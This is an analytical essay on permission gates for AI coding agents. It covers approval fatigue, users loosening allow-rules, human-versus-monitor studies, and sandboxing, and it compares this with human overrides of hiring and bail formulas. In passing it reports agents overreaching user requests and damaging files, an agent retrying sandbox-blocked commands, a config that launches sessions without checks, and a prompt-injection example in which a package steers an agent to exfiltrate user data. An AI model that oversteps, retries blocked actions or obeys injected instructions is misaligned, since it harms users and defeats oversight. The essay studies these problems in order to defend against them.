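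Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands and three other risky kinds of action without close review. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), products show full diffs for file edits and mostly a single line of raw text for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those and uninformative prompts in 31. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

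Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Approvals like these are a doubtful standard for judging a gate. OpenAI reported that its reviewer approved 99.1% of the escalated actions that users had approved, but some of those users may not have read the requests.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see clearly what it is doing, have real control over it and have time to act. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

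### Rules that users loosen

Users can also avoid prompts by changing the rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which permits nearly as much. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. The share of users with their own allow-rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

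OpenAI's staff had done much the same with their rules for Python. Trębacz and colleagues also found a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another Codex session without the usual checks.

This weakens one of the main arguments for fixed rules, which is that people can read and test a rule before any agent runs. The rule they tested may no longer be in force a few months later. An organisation can prevent this by locking its settings, but its developers will then face every prompt the locked rules produce.

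### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's largest study of human approval measured how people responded to a plainly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, but the command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

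The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six, so we can calculate the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

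If either the person or auto mode could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone. People caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it stopped.

Who has the final say matters much more. If auto mode had referred all 937 commands to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had answered as they did, only 137 would have been stopped, or 13% of the total of 1,053. Likewise, a fixed denylist that matched all 1,053 commands but only asked the testers about them would have prevented 143. People might take a rare warning more seriously than one prompt among dozens, but the study didn't test that.

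Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention as prompts accumulate. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If those with longer sessions were less careful from the start, fatigue explains less of the decline.

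The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and they knew that somebody was evaluating them. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more closely. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much harmless work auto mode would have blocked. Most importantly for the choice between gates, Anthropic did not test a fixed-rule gate. Clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest for a denylist to recognise, so a denylist that blocked them outright might have done well.

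Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. His example is a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files using a second package that secretly sends out the user's data. A person asked to approve that command would struggle to spot the attack, just as a monitor would, because the command looks like an ordinary step in running the tests.

### Flagged sessions from real use

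Among flagged sessions, Anthropic found severe unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manual ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. This comparison avoids the artificial setting but has other weaknesses. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded the harm, and "severe" meant a score of at least seven out of ten, where seven is something like deleting rows from a production database. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

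Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions each include six with severe harm, and the systems flag all twelve. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. These counts are invented, as Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones. Differences in the work people do in each mode could also bias the comparison in either direction.

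The comparison also doesn't isolate human judgment, because a user's broad allow-rules stay active under manual approval, while auto mode sets them aside. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. That harm would still count against manual approval as people use it, but the loosened rules would be at fault.

### Rules that ask

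*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did test fixed rules, though for everyday tasks such as email and travel. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or reject every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

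| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Prompts about overreach that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, so its recall was perfect if asking counts as stopping. Users then approved nearly half of them. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but another 148 went ahead, 133 of them after participants were asked and approved them.

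Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't requested but few people would mind. The difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance once Yan corrects for multiple comparisons. Participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they saw few prompts, the prompts were in plain language, and a large share described actions they hadn't requested.

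### When managers and judges overrule a formula

A person who approves a blocked action overrules the gate. Economists have measured how well people use the power to overrule in hiring and bail decisions, where they can compare the exceptions people make with later outcomes.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted good performance. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain in jobs where the median worker left after 99 days.

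The researchers then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one remained available. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers they hired stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Some passed-over applicants were hired later, which allowed a more direct check. Green applicants hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, and that difference was uncertain.

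Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicants may have turned one down. They also warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled work. They found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive, which would have justified their shorter stays.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in one American city, who decided whether defendants went free before trial in 37,855 cases with the help of a points-based risk score. The judges overruled the score's recommendation in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention. A judge who releases more defendants will see more later offences, so the paper compares each judge's results with those the score would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody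 can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the paper estimates this from the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the score when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the score. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges used relevant facts that the score left out and reported considering matters such as mental health and money. The weaker judges reacted more to vivid but uninformative events, such as the arrest of a different defendant for a violent crime.

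### Who should be able to lift a block

In both studies, people overruled a formula that had been fitted to outcomes. Most rules in a coding agent's gate have not been fitted this way, so an exception to one of them may well be an improvement. How often overriding a block is a mistake depends on both the rule and whoever overrides it.

Take a model that may lift a rule's block after reading the conversation, as Claude Code's monitor may with its "soft deny" rules. Suppose it has the error rates that Anthropic published in March, missing 17% of harmful actions and stopping 0.4% of harmless ones, and that these rates hold for actions a rule has already blocked. Consider 100 blocks under each of two rules:

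| Rule | Harmful actions among 100 blocks | Harmless actions the model releases | Harmful actions the model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude ban that mostly stops ordinary work | 5 | about 95 | about 1 |
| Narrow ban that mostly stops real damage | 90 | about 10 | about 15 |

Letting the model override the first rule removes nearly all of that rule's needless blocks. Letting it override the second would release mostly harmful actions. A ban on every `git push --delete` is probably closer to the first rule, and a ban on deleting the production database is probably closer to the second. Real blocked actions may be harder to judge than Anthropic's test cases, so a team would have to log and check the actions the model releases.

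Whether the user may lift a block is partly a different question. A judge predicts what a defendant will do, but a user who asks for a branch to be deleted is giving permission, and nobody knows better what the user wants. This is the clearest example of a broken-leg case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the gate doesn't take into account. But the user may know much less about what a command will do, and can't consent for a colleague whose work is on the branch.

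Clicking "approve" on an unread command therefore conveys less than typing "delete fix/cart-total from the server", which names the action and the target. A gate could require such a statement before it lifts a block. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that monitors apply these statements fairly well, but none of the studies here tested whether people still write them carefully after 50 requests.

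For the few rules that users should not override out of habit, designers can put the override somewhere other than the usual prompts, as Claude Code does with its built-in hard deny. The files an agent works on have even less authority over the gate than the user does. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings can't start a session with permission checks off; Claude Code starts in manual mode instead. Otherwise, anyone who could change a shared project could disable the gate for everyone who opened it.

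### Fewer prompts without a model

Defenders of fixed rules can accept all the evidence on fatigue and still reject learned monitors. They argue that people face too many prompts because the rules judge commands one at a time, and that a sandbox lets the agent work freely where it can do little damage.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A program outside the sandbox checks each network connection against a list of approved sites. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures may differ because the products required approval for different actions before sandboxing, and neither company explains its measurement in detail.

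Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose this approach over more detailed allowlists. Zed, which makes a code editor, also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, arguing that agents can't be trusted to know what a user would want. Anthropic relies on more than its monitor. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports the company's argument that safety depends on deterministic limits on files, network access and execution, and not solely on prompts or safeguards in the model.

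The reduction in prompts helps, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. An 84% cut would turn 50 prompts into eight. If fatigue caused the decline in Anthropic's tester study, that cut would keep users near the start of the curve, but even there, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands. The remaining prompts also appear when the agent tries to leave the sandbox, most often to reach the internet in Cursor's case. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the sandbox alone would have left 720 interruptions, while adding the reviewing model left three.

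Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools or its connections to outside services. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agent kept retrying commands that its sandbox had blocked, until the team changed the error messages to show which restriction was responsible.

Some fixed limits can apply beyond the user's machine. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the user's real git credentials. It sends each git operation to a program outside the sandbox, which adds the credentials only after checking, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for that session. Such a check should stop both `git push origin --delete fix/cart-total` and the equivalent `git push origin :fix/cart-total`, without a prompt that a tired user might approve. If the user wants the shared branch deleted, someone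 has to do it outside the session.
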